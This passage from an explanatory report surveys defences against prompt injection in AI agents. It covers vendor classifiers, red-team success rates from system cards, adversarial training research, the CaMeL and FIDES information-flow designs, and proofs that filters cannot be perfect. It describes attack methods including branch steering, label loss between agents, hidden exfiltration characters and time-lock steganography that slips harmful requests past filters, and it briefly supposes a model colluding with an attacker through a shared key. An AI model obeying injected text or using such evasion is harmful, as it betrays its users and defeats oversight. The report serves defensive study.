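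Google also uses a classifier to detect injections. According to daily.dev, it runs in parallel with the model that plans the agent's actions. Separate rules restrict which sites the agent can read or use, and the user must confirm sensitive steps such as payments.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on finding attacks and retraining the model. When it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, listed model training, overlapping guardrails and new detection systems among its defences, in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). OpenAI has also trained an AI attacker with reinforcement learning. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) presents this as a way to find and fix weaknesses before criminals use them. ITPro reports that when the attacker finds a new technique, OpenAI trains updated agents to resist it.

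Microsoft protects its email assistant with Prompt Shields and with fixed rules that block known ways of stealing data.

### Anthropic's results with and without safeguards

Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives detailed results for its Fable 5.1 model. The company released a successor two months later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the table, an attempt succeeds if the agent follows the injected instruction, and an attacker wins a scenario if at least one attempt succeeds.

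| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios |
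| Browser | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 110 scenarios |

The safeguards were probes alone in the first three tests and the full auto mode in the browser test.

The attackers adapted to different degrees. For the coding tests, the security company Gray Swan trained an attacking system on the same 40 scenarios it later used for the test. It trained the earlier attacker against older Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones. The stronger attacker trained longer on more varied attacks. In the computer test, the attacker also optimised its attacks against the test cases. Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive.

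The browser attacks were much less adaptive, because testers developed them against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on Fable 5.1. The absence of successes therefore shows that auto mode stopped a set of good attacks made for another model. Even for attacks of this kind, 110 scenarios are too few to establish a success rate close to zero. If attackers could succeed in 2.7% of scenarios, a random sample of 110 would still contain no successes about one time in twenty.

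In the harder coding test, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters but fully protected only two of the 40 scenarios. They would make a single attempt much less likely to succeed but would do little to stop an attacker who can keep trying.

Another safeguard made the agent easier to hijack. Fable 5.1 has a separate classifier that looks for requests related to hacking and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the harder coding test, the older model handled about 64% of requests, and when probes were not used, every successful attack came through it. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups may have contained different kinds of attack. Still, the result resembles a problem with the browser filters, which sometimes exposed sites to attacks that would otherwise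 have failed. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Anthropic's models have improved on its browser tests. Willison (2025) reports that in August 2025, attacks succeeded in 23.6% of 123 test cases without mitigations. On a later test, VentureBeat reports that attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. The tests changed several times, so these figures do not form a single trend, but the two models' results on the later test are comparable.

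Changing the test can also make the same model look worse. Gray Swan's benchmark consists of fixed attacks that worked on several models. In July, attackers with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5. By September, the version of the benchmark that Anthropic reported on had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%. The September set-up also sent some requests to older models.

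### What the other companies report

The same benchmark allows a rough comparison between companies. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the other companies' models may have had some. But the attacks were fixed, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well on known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

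According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. A score on known attacks can't be compared with scores from Anthropic's adaptive coding tests.

The closest equivalent for Google is the small test by Kurakin and colleagues, in which attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios despite the company's external defences. Microsoft's product page for Prompt Shields has no comparable figures.

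None of these companies presents the problem as solved. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that it was "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". Google calls it an open challenge and says its layers should make it "difficult and costly for attackers to cause harm". Anthropic calls prevention one of its highest priorities, and Microsoft presents Prompt Shields as one of several layers.

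These statements describe defence in depth, but the companies also want people to rely on their agents. Stuckey said OpenAI's long-term goal was for users to trust the agent with their browser as they would trust a competent, security-aware colleague. Users with that much trust would probably let the agent read private mail and spend money with little supervision, and so would in practice be treating its defences as a security boundary.

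### When the same text defeats every layer

Suppose a model, a probe and an action classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If instead the same attacks defeat all three, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. The true figure can be anywhere between zero and 10%, because one layer can also stop attacks that another misses.

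It is a poor assumption that layers fail independently when they have similar training data or process the same text in similar ways. The assumption is even worse against adaptive attackers, who also got past stacked detectors in tests by Nasr and colleagues.

Anthropic's results offer weak evidence that models and probes fail on some of the same attacks. With the stronger coding attacker, probes reduced the rate of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% when the model reasoned before answering, stopping about four in five of the attacks that would have worked. Sonnet 5 was much more resistant without probes, at 19.47%, but adding them only reduced its rate to 15.76%, stopping about one in five. Attacks good enough to fool Sonnet 5 may also have been harder for the probes to recognise, or the probes may work less well on that model. Anthropic does not report which explanation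 is right.

Layers are less likely to miss the same attack if they use different information. Google's critic and Anthropic's action classifier both examine what the agent is about to do, so an attacker who disguises an instruction as a routine company notice still has to get a suspicious action approved. The disguise helps more if the action is also routine. In an accounts department, for example, sending an invoice to a new address may be what the user wanted.

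### When many assistants read the same text

A stored payload can also get many chances to work. Suppose an injected instruction in a shared document succeeds in 1% of readings. If 100 readings are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

This calculation assumes that the text succeeds or fails independently at each reading. At the other extreme, the text might work every time on one kind of system and never on the other 99. A company that uses one system for all 100 readings would then have a 1% chance of 100 successes and a 99% chance of none. The expected number of successes is still one, but the company now has a small chance of a very large incident, where before it would probably have had a small one.

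Real readings fall between these extremes. A model's answers vary, and users ask different questions and retrieve different documents. But employees of one company usually use the same assistant and classifier, and the provider may run both for thousands of other companies. A text that reliably passes one copy of the classifier will pass the others too.

The system card shows that repeated attempts can be far from independent. Against Fable 5.1 with probes, the earlier coding attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts. If attempts were independent and each had that chance of success, 200 attempts would have produced at least one success in about 39 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in only 18, so its successes were concentrated in the easier scenarios. Anthropic's computer test of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attempts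 succeeded without safeguards. At that rate, at least one of 30 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, but the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

### Advantages over browser filters

The provider of an AI agent can update a classifier on its own servers, perhaps within hours, and protect every customer at once. This avoids the slow browser updates that Lawrence blamed for long-lived bypasses of Microsoft's filter.

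But a provider first has to learn of the attack and find a fix that doesn't block ordinary text. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak without customers having to install anything, but the fix still took from January to May 2025.

Providers can also observe failed attacks. When Internet Explorer's filter disabled a script, Microsoft had no easy way to tell whether it had stopped an attack. An AI provider can log the document that triggered a classifier, the user's request and what the agent did next. If an attacker sends 50 versions of an email to a company and the classifier flags 40, the provider can study those 40 and may be able to find the other ten.

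The advantage is greatest against attackers who experiment on their targets. It disappears if they practise on their own copy of the detector. If they practise through their own account, the provider can notice only if it recognises some of the attempts as attacks. After practising, a careful attacker may send a single email that no classifier flags, leaving nothing unusual in the logs.

Finally, the layers force attackers to make more attempts before one succeeds. In the harder coding test, the attacker succeeded in more than half of attempts without probes and about one in eight with them. An automated attacker can easily make six or seven extra attempts, but they are a greater obstacle for someone who has to plant each version in a stranger's mailbox and wait for an assistant to read it.

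Google now offers researchers up to $20,000 for reporting weaknesses in Chrome's agent, according to daily.dev. The rewards apply to the agent's security in general, so they do not show that Google regards its injection classifier as a security boundary.

### Does training on more attacks help?

Fast updates are useful only if each one makes the system harder to attack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks produces a more resistant agent.

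They used two existing attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks. They kept every attack that worked and trained a copy of the model on each tool's collection. Then they attacked the trained agents with three methods not used in the training, two of which adapted their attacks over about 250 attempts per task.

Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. But when the researchers trained agents on these collections by reinforcement learning, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack. The most successful of the three new methods hijacked it in 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

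The larger collection also gave worse results in two of the other three comparisons, which used a different model or training method, but these gaps were small. There were only 40 test tasks. In the first comparison, 19 were hijacked with the larger collection and 11 with the smaller one. The other three came to 11 against 10, 8 against 6, and 5 against 6. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected Qwen model.

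The study compares agents trained on larger and smaller collections. It does not show that training made an agent easier to hijack than it was before training. It examines the agents themselves, not separate classifiers, and the models are far smaller than those in commercial products.

He and colleagues suggest that the larger collections contained many versions of the same few tricks. An attack tool gets a reward whenever an attack works, so once it finds a successful trick, such as claiming the user's task is already complete, it can keep collecting rewards by applying that trick to new tasks. Both tools have features that encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. An agent trained on a thousand rewordings of one trick may learn to resist it but remain vulnerable to others.

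To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, and grouped the descriptions into strategies. They measured how well the strategies in each collection explained a separate set of attacks. For both tools, this score stopped improving early, even though the collections kept growing. The result is suggestive, since the measure relies on a language model's judgement.

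Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward for successful attacks that use an unfamiliar strategy. It also trains the agent to continue with the user's task instead of stopping when it reads something suspicious. Adaptive attacks on the resulting agents succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 tasks. The hardened Qwen model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% before training. After training with the standard methods, the completion rate of one agent based on the other model had fallen from 40% to 15%.

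This weakens the claim that a provider becomes safer simply by collecting and blocking more attacks. It doesn't refute OpenAI's approach, which prioritises attacks that the current agent fails to resist. That should exclude attacks the agent has already learned to handle, although it could still include new versions of old tricks. A provider's count of discovered attacks is therefore weak evidence of security unless the provider also shows how many different weaknesses those attacks exploit.

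### What classifiers have achieved against jailbreaks

The best evidence that a classifier can withstand long adversarial testing comes from work on jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden information from a model. In early 2025, Anthropic published research on Constitutional Classifiers, which check both the user's prompt and the model's answer for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples that language models wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content.

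Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version of the classifiers. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions, and none of them found one. That version refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical one, which increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. In a public challenge that February, four participants got past the newer version on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

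Anthropic still uses misuse classifiers in its products. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic says it tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests. They trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher claimed to have bypassed the safeguards, Anthropic conducted its own review of recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had used a bypass to produce genuinely dangerous content.

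These results don't transfer directly to prompt injection. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can recognise them from the content alone, but an injected instruction may use the same words as a genuine office request. A jailbreak also has to produce the forbidden information in the model's answer, where a second classifier can inspect it, but an injection may produce only an ordinary email.

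Mistakes also have different consequences for jailbreak and injection classifiers. He and colleagues note that a model can respond to a jailbreak by refusing the whole request. An agent that reads a poisoned email has to ignore the injected instruction and still use the rest of the message for the user's task. Anthropic can tolerate false positives on a few dangerous subjects because most people rarely ask about them. Ordinary business email is full of instructions, so an equally cautious injection classifier would frequently interrupt people's work.

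## Separating trusted instructions from untrusted text: CaMeL and the UK cyber agency's advice

The layers in commercial agents make injected instructions less likely to succeed. Developers can also assume that an agent will sometimes obey such an instruction, and limit what the agent can do when it does. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended this approach in December 2025, and a research system called CaMeL puts it into practice.

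### Why a database can separate instructions from data

David C, writing for the NCSC, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. If a website joins a visitor's text to its own command, the database may treat part of that text as a command too.

Parameterised queries solve this problem. The recipe site sends the database a command with a gap in it, shown here by a question mark:

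`SELECT title FROM recipes WHERE author = ?`

The site sends the visitor's text separately, and the database uses it only as a value for the gap. Suppose a visitor looks for recipes by O'Brien. If the site wrote the name into the command between quotation marks, the database could read the apostrophe as the end of the name and the letters after it as part of the command. With a parameterised query, the apostrophe is another character to search for, and nobody has to check the name for signs of an attack.

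A language model has no such gap, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C thinks detection, training and marking outside text all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks, so developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and it took a decade of data leaks to make safer methods normal.

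### An "inherently confusable deputy"

A confused deputy is a program that someone with few permissions tricks into using its greater permissions on their behalf. The ServiceNow agents that copied a confidential record for an ordinary user fit this description. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks programmers can only reduce the risk and the damage. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

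He advises developers to focus on safeguards in ordinary code that restrict what a system can do, rather than only trying to keep malicious text out. He is wary of deny-listing (blocklisting) because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A trained classifier can recognise some rewordings that a list of phrases would miss, but the adaptive tests showed that attackers can get past classifiers by rewording too. He also tells buyers to be wary of any product whose makers claim it can "stop" prompt injection.

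He recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent that opens an applicant's CV could then do only what the applicant could do. It could not read other applicants' files or send email from the employer's account, so a hidden instruction to do either would fail even if the model followed it.

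The rule is easy to apply when an agent has a narrow job and reads text from one outsider. But an assistant that answers a customer's email using the company's files needs the company's privileges for part of the task. CaMeL is designed to allow such tasks by tracking each piece of data separately.

### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They built on a two-model design that Willison had proposed in 2023. In that design, a planner model can use tools but never reads outside text, which is processed by a reader model that has no tools.

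Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system with a request to send Bob a document that he asked for at a meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The planner turns the request into a short program. It receives the user's words and a description of the tools, but not the notes.
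2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs something from the notes, the interpreter passes them to the reader and stores the answer without showing it to the planner.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may see it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels, much as marks followed untrusted characters in the browser built by Stock and colleagues.
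4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these policies as Python functions that allow or deny the call and give a reason.

In simplified form, the program might be:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
title = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
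send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose the email policy allows only recipients the user already trusts. If the notes contain Bob's usual address, the interpreter sends the document. If the address is unfamiliar, the interpreter asks the user to approve the message, whether a colleague mistyped the address or an attacker replaced it.

The attacker also can't add a step, such as a second email, because the planner finished the program before the interpreter opened the notes. Willison's earlier design also had this protection but lacked the labels, so the reader could have returned the attacker's address and the system would have sent the document there.

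### Results on AgentDojo

The first version of the CaMeL paper, from March 2025, reported that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, a figure that Tallam and Miller (2025) repeat in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. The revised version, from June 2025, reports 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

CaMeL also requires more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. Willison points out that the reader can be a smaller, cheaper model than the planner, perhaps running on the user's own computer.

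Other researchers have had less success with CaMeL on harmless tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of the released code on all of AgentDojo. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran the banking tasks with and without the policy checks. Their figures here combine results from two models, and some of their attack runs did not finish.

| Test of CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
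|---|---|---|
| All of AgentDojo | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| Banking, policy checks off | 66 of 96 | 5 of 622 |
| Banking, policy checks on | 36 of 96 | 0 of 588 |

Both groups were comparing CaMeL with their own systems, so they had less reason than its developers to get the best out of it. They also used different models and settings. Even so, the banking results suggest that most of the protection comes from having the planner write its program before the system reads any outside text. With the checks off, this still stopped almost every attack. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that the program would never contain. Turning the checks on stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks.

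These were standard attacks that nobody had adapted to CaMeL. An attacker who knew the design would probably try to change the values the program handles rather than add steps, and the policy checks are meant to prevent that. Rewording an instruction helps the attacker much less than it does against a classifier, because the planner never reads the untrusted text.

A detector can look better on fixed attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly generated cases:

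| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | not reported |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| DeBERTa detector | 7.5% | 40% |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |

PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, would be the better choice for a user who faced only attacks like these. But Nasr and colleagues found that detectors miss far more attacks once the attacker adapts.

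### Who writes the policies, and who approves the exceptions

CaMeL's developers concede that someone has to write and update the policies. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend keeping the rules in one place, in a language designed for access policies. This would make mistakes easier to find, but someone would still have to make decisions such as which staff may send a contract outside the company.

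A strict policy also produces many requests for approval, and people who see too many tend to approve them without reading. Willison notes that even experts make mistakes when tired, and gives the example of a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. A careful user can also miss an attack. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a draft email can carry stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen.

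The reply is that labels let a system ask less often. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose assistant is answering his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco has asked about them. Once the assistant has read both messages, only people who were entitled to see both may receive its reply without approval:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

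Marco isn't in the result, so the system asks Alex before replying to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco into her message, the result would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the assistant could have replied without asking Alex.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also argues for strict rules, even ones that block a lot of legitimate work. In its worst-case test of another system, part of the agent received the attacker's instruction as its whole task. Up to 42% of attacks succeeded without the rules, and none succeeded with them. An action that passes such a check complies with the policy, so nobody needs to approve it. A classifier's "harmless" verdict doesn't guarantee this. But a badly written policy can permit a harmful action every time.

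### Tasks that don't fit a fixed plan

Some tasks require an agent to read something before it can decide what to do. In Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues' *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), most failures on harmless tasks occurred because CaMeL had fixed its program too early. An ordinary agent can add a step when a tool returns something unexpected, but CaMeL can adapt only if its planner has already written a branch for that case.

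Better models reduce this problem. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's developers, took part in the study.

Operating a computer through its screen is harder to plan, because the agent may meet a cookie notice, a login page or a window that is already open. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for such events in advance. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. About half of each program consisted of alternatives that a given run would not use. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

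A fixed plan offers the least protection when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document. In one banking task, the agent must read a file and do exactly what is written there. Garby and colleagues found that the planner sometimes wrote a program that could carry out any instruction the file might contain. With the policy checks off, an attacker who controlled the file could choose the agent's actions.

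### False content and gaps in the labels

CaMeL doesn't ensure that a document's content is true. If an applicant's CV falsely lists a degree, or a hidden line makes the model reading it describe the applicant as outstanding, the program will still run as planned and the user will get a misleading summary.

The same problem is more serious with payments. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and someone has replaced the file with a bill of their own. A policy can block every payment that depends on the file, but then the agent can't pay genuine bills either. Only two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded against Garby and colleagues' own system, and both were of this kind. CaMeL's developers had recorded a similar case and said CaMeL wasn't meant to prevent it.

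False content can also influence which branch of a program runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The planner had included a step to close such notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site. A policy is of little use here, because a click at a point on the screen can do anything from closing a notice to deleting a file.

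Other weaknesses come from how CaMeL tracks its labels. Suppose a program describes an account as "large" and changes this to "small" only if the balance is below a limit. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so the interpreter doesn't mark the description as secret. Anyone who sees the word "large" still learns that the balance is not below the limit. Garby and colleagues found this gap and built their own system with machine-checked proofs that rule out such leaks.

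Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill et al. set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague. The first agent retrieved the details from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction. The second put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outside address.

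The researchers' remedy resembles a parameterised query. An agent sends its instruction in one channel and any text from a tool in another, and the receiving planner receives only the instruction. Across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels. No attack succeeded against one of the models even without these defences, which suggests that the attacks were not very strong.

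### Simpler designs for narrower agents

Many products don't need an agent that can attempt any task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CaMeL, argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend limiting each agent so that, once it has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to do this:

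| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. | Very little through outside text, since the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads outside text. | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | Get a wrong answer about one document |
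| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text. | Alter what the reading model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL. | Alter the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer. | Influence the answer through retrieved text |

The map-reduce pattern suits the folder of CVs. The employer could give each CV to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a score from 1 to 10. Ordinary code would then sort the scores. A hidden line in one CV could still earn that applicant a 10, but it could not change another applicant's score or send anyone's details to a stranger. The employer would lose the written summaries in exchange for this protection, which is the sort of trade the researchers have in mind.

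An agent limited to a fixed list of actions can still be unsafe. If it has permission to search for files and move them, an attacker may get it to find a confidential file and move it to a shared drive. Developers therefore have to consider what the permitted actions can do together.

### Early products

Microsoft now offers developers a system of this type, called FIDES. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May as an experimental part of its software for building agents. Microsoft has also added experimental support for it to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool.

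One of Microsoft's examples is an agent that sorts bug reports from the public. Once the agent has read a stranger's report, the system blocks it from changing the project's files without approval. Once it has read a private file, it can't post a public comment. An injected instruction might still cause the agent to open a private file, but the agent could not publish its contents.

FIDES lets the model choose its next step as it goes, which avoids some of CaMeL's trouble with unexpected results. By default, it hides untrusted text from the main model and has a second model without tools process it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the research behind the product, explains that the system hides a result only when showing it would tighten the restrictions on the agent. Without this hiding, a single untrusted message in the model's input would restrict everything the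 agent did afterwards.

The most serious limitation Microsoft lists is that the software treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. A developer who forgets to label the tool that reads email would leave the agent unprotected against injected instructions in the mailbox. Microsoft is asking developers whether such data should count as untrusted instead, which would be safer but would interrupt more tasks.

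In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Google says that CaMeL and the two-model design partly inspired the critic that checks each of the Chrome agent's actions against the user's request. However, the agent's planning model still reads web pages. A component that never sees web content decides which sites the agent may read for a task and where it may also click or type. Google first released a simpler version of this restriction that tracks only the sites where the agent may act.

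### What a classifier can still do

A classifier can examine content, which the labels don't take into account. In the case of the replaced bill, Garby and colleagues write that the agent would have to recognise the file's content as suspicious. A classifier could compare a bill with the supplier's earlier ones and ask the user about a new account number. It would make mistakes, but it would have to judge only bills, not every text the agent reads.

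CaMeL also treats the user's whole request as trusted, although users sometimes paste in text from elsewhere. Tallam and Miller propose screening the request before the planner receives it, and checking the final answer in case it repeats a hidden instruction to a human reader. But part of their screening would look for particular phrases, the kind of deny-listing that David C warns against.

A detector can also help with stored text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a shop's chatbot that answers questions from internal documents, and suggest scanning the documents if there are too many to check by hand. They consider the risk low because the documents come from inside the company, and add that the company could probably identify the employee responsible for an attack.

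Alarms are also useful for monitoring. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, and advises companies to log and investigate failed tool calls. If a classifier flagged an email and a series of refused actions followed shortly afterwards, that would be a good reason to look at the sender's other messages.

In Chrome, the classifier checks every page the agent sees and can block actions based on content it flags as an attack. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't catch every attack. If it misses a malicious instruction on a recipe page while the agent is buying ingredients, the limits on which sites the agent can use should still keep it out of the user's bank account.

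## What has been proved about the limits of filters

Attackers have bypassed most of the filters described so far, which shows only that those filters are imperfect. Researchers have also proved that, for some tasks, no filter can be perfect. Each proof makes assumptions about what the filter has to decide, how much computing it can do, or what information it has.

### Why no program can detect every virus

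Fred Cohen defined a computer virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a possibly modified copy of itself. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), he proved that no detector can correctly decide for every possible program whether it is a virus.

Suppose a perfect virus detector exists. A programmer could then write a program that runs the detector on the program's own code, does nothing if the detector reports a virus, and infects another file if the detector reports a harmless program. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a perfect virus detector can't exist.

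The proof shows that no detector can avoid both false alarms and misses. A detector that may raise false alarms can flag every program it cannot classify, including the one in the proof.

In *Computer Viruses* (1987), Cohen added that any particular virus can be caught by some detector, but no detector catches them all. Watching what programs do doesn't solve the problem, because viruses use the same system services as legitimate software. Even a compiler, which translates source code, fits Cohen's definition of a virus, because it can produce a new version of itself. He suggested looking for events that are rare in normal use and accepting some errors, but warned that an attacker who knew the alarm threshold could stay below it.

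Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, replies that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Defenders can aim for methods that work well in practice even if none works in every case.

### Judging what a text means or will cause

Cohen's result resembles Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no algorithm can always determine whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has it or none does. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied the theorem to language models, which can read and write programs. A filter that had to block all malware and pass all harmless code would have to solve an undecidable problem.

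The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because real texts and computer memories have limited size. They therefore proved a second result for outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any code the user describes, and that the user may know how to reverse the code when the filter lacks that information.

Suppose a filter permits a soup recipe and forbids instructions for a bomb. Some encoding turns those instructions into exactly that recipe, so the recipe might be the forbidden text in encoded form. The same is true of every other permitted text. If the filter must block anything that might be an encoded forbidden text, it has to block everything.

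That is an extreme standard. A code invented to turn one soup recipe into bomb instructions would have to contain much of the instructions. Ordinary encryption is more practical because one short key works for any message, and Glukhov and colleagues describe an attack that uses it. But encrypted text usually looks like nonsense, and an operator who accepts some false positives can have the filter block unreadable text.

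Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, state more exactly when a perfect filter is possible. For a model that can produce every finite text, a filter can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones if and only if the rule for what is forbidden is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always correctly determine whether a text breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would perform a harmful action is not, and any filter for it makes infinitely many mistakes.

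If texts have a maximum length, a perfect filter always exists in principle, because it could be a list of every forbidden text up to that length. But if the rule for what is forbidden is undecidable, no general method can produce the right filter for every length. A perfect filter may also be impractical to run.

### Filters that do less work than the model

An operator usually wants a filter that takes much less compute to run than the assistant. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no such filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones.

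Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a long, predictable time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. One is to calculate

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two large secret primes. The solver starts with *r*, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeats this *t* times. Anyone who knows the primes has a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the steps one after another.

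In outline, the proof works like this:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices between words. The attacker replaces this randomness with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which also look random. The resulting prompt looks ordinary.
3. The model recovers the hidden data from the choice of words, solves the puzzle and decrypts the request.
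4. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

Ball and colleagues also proved that if the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key, even a filter with more computing time fails. They have a similar result for filters on the model's output, in a setting where it is hard to tell whether an answer is harmful.

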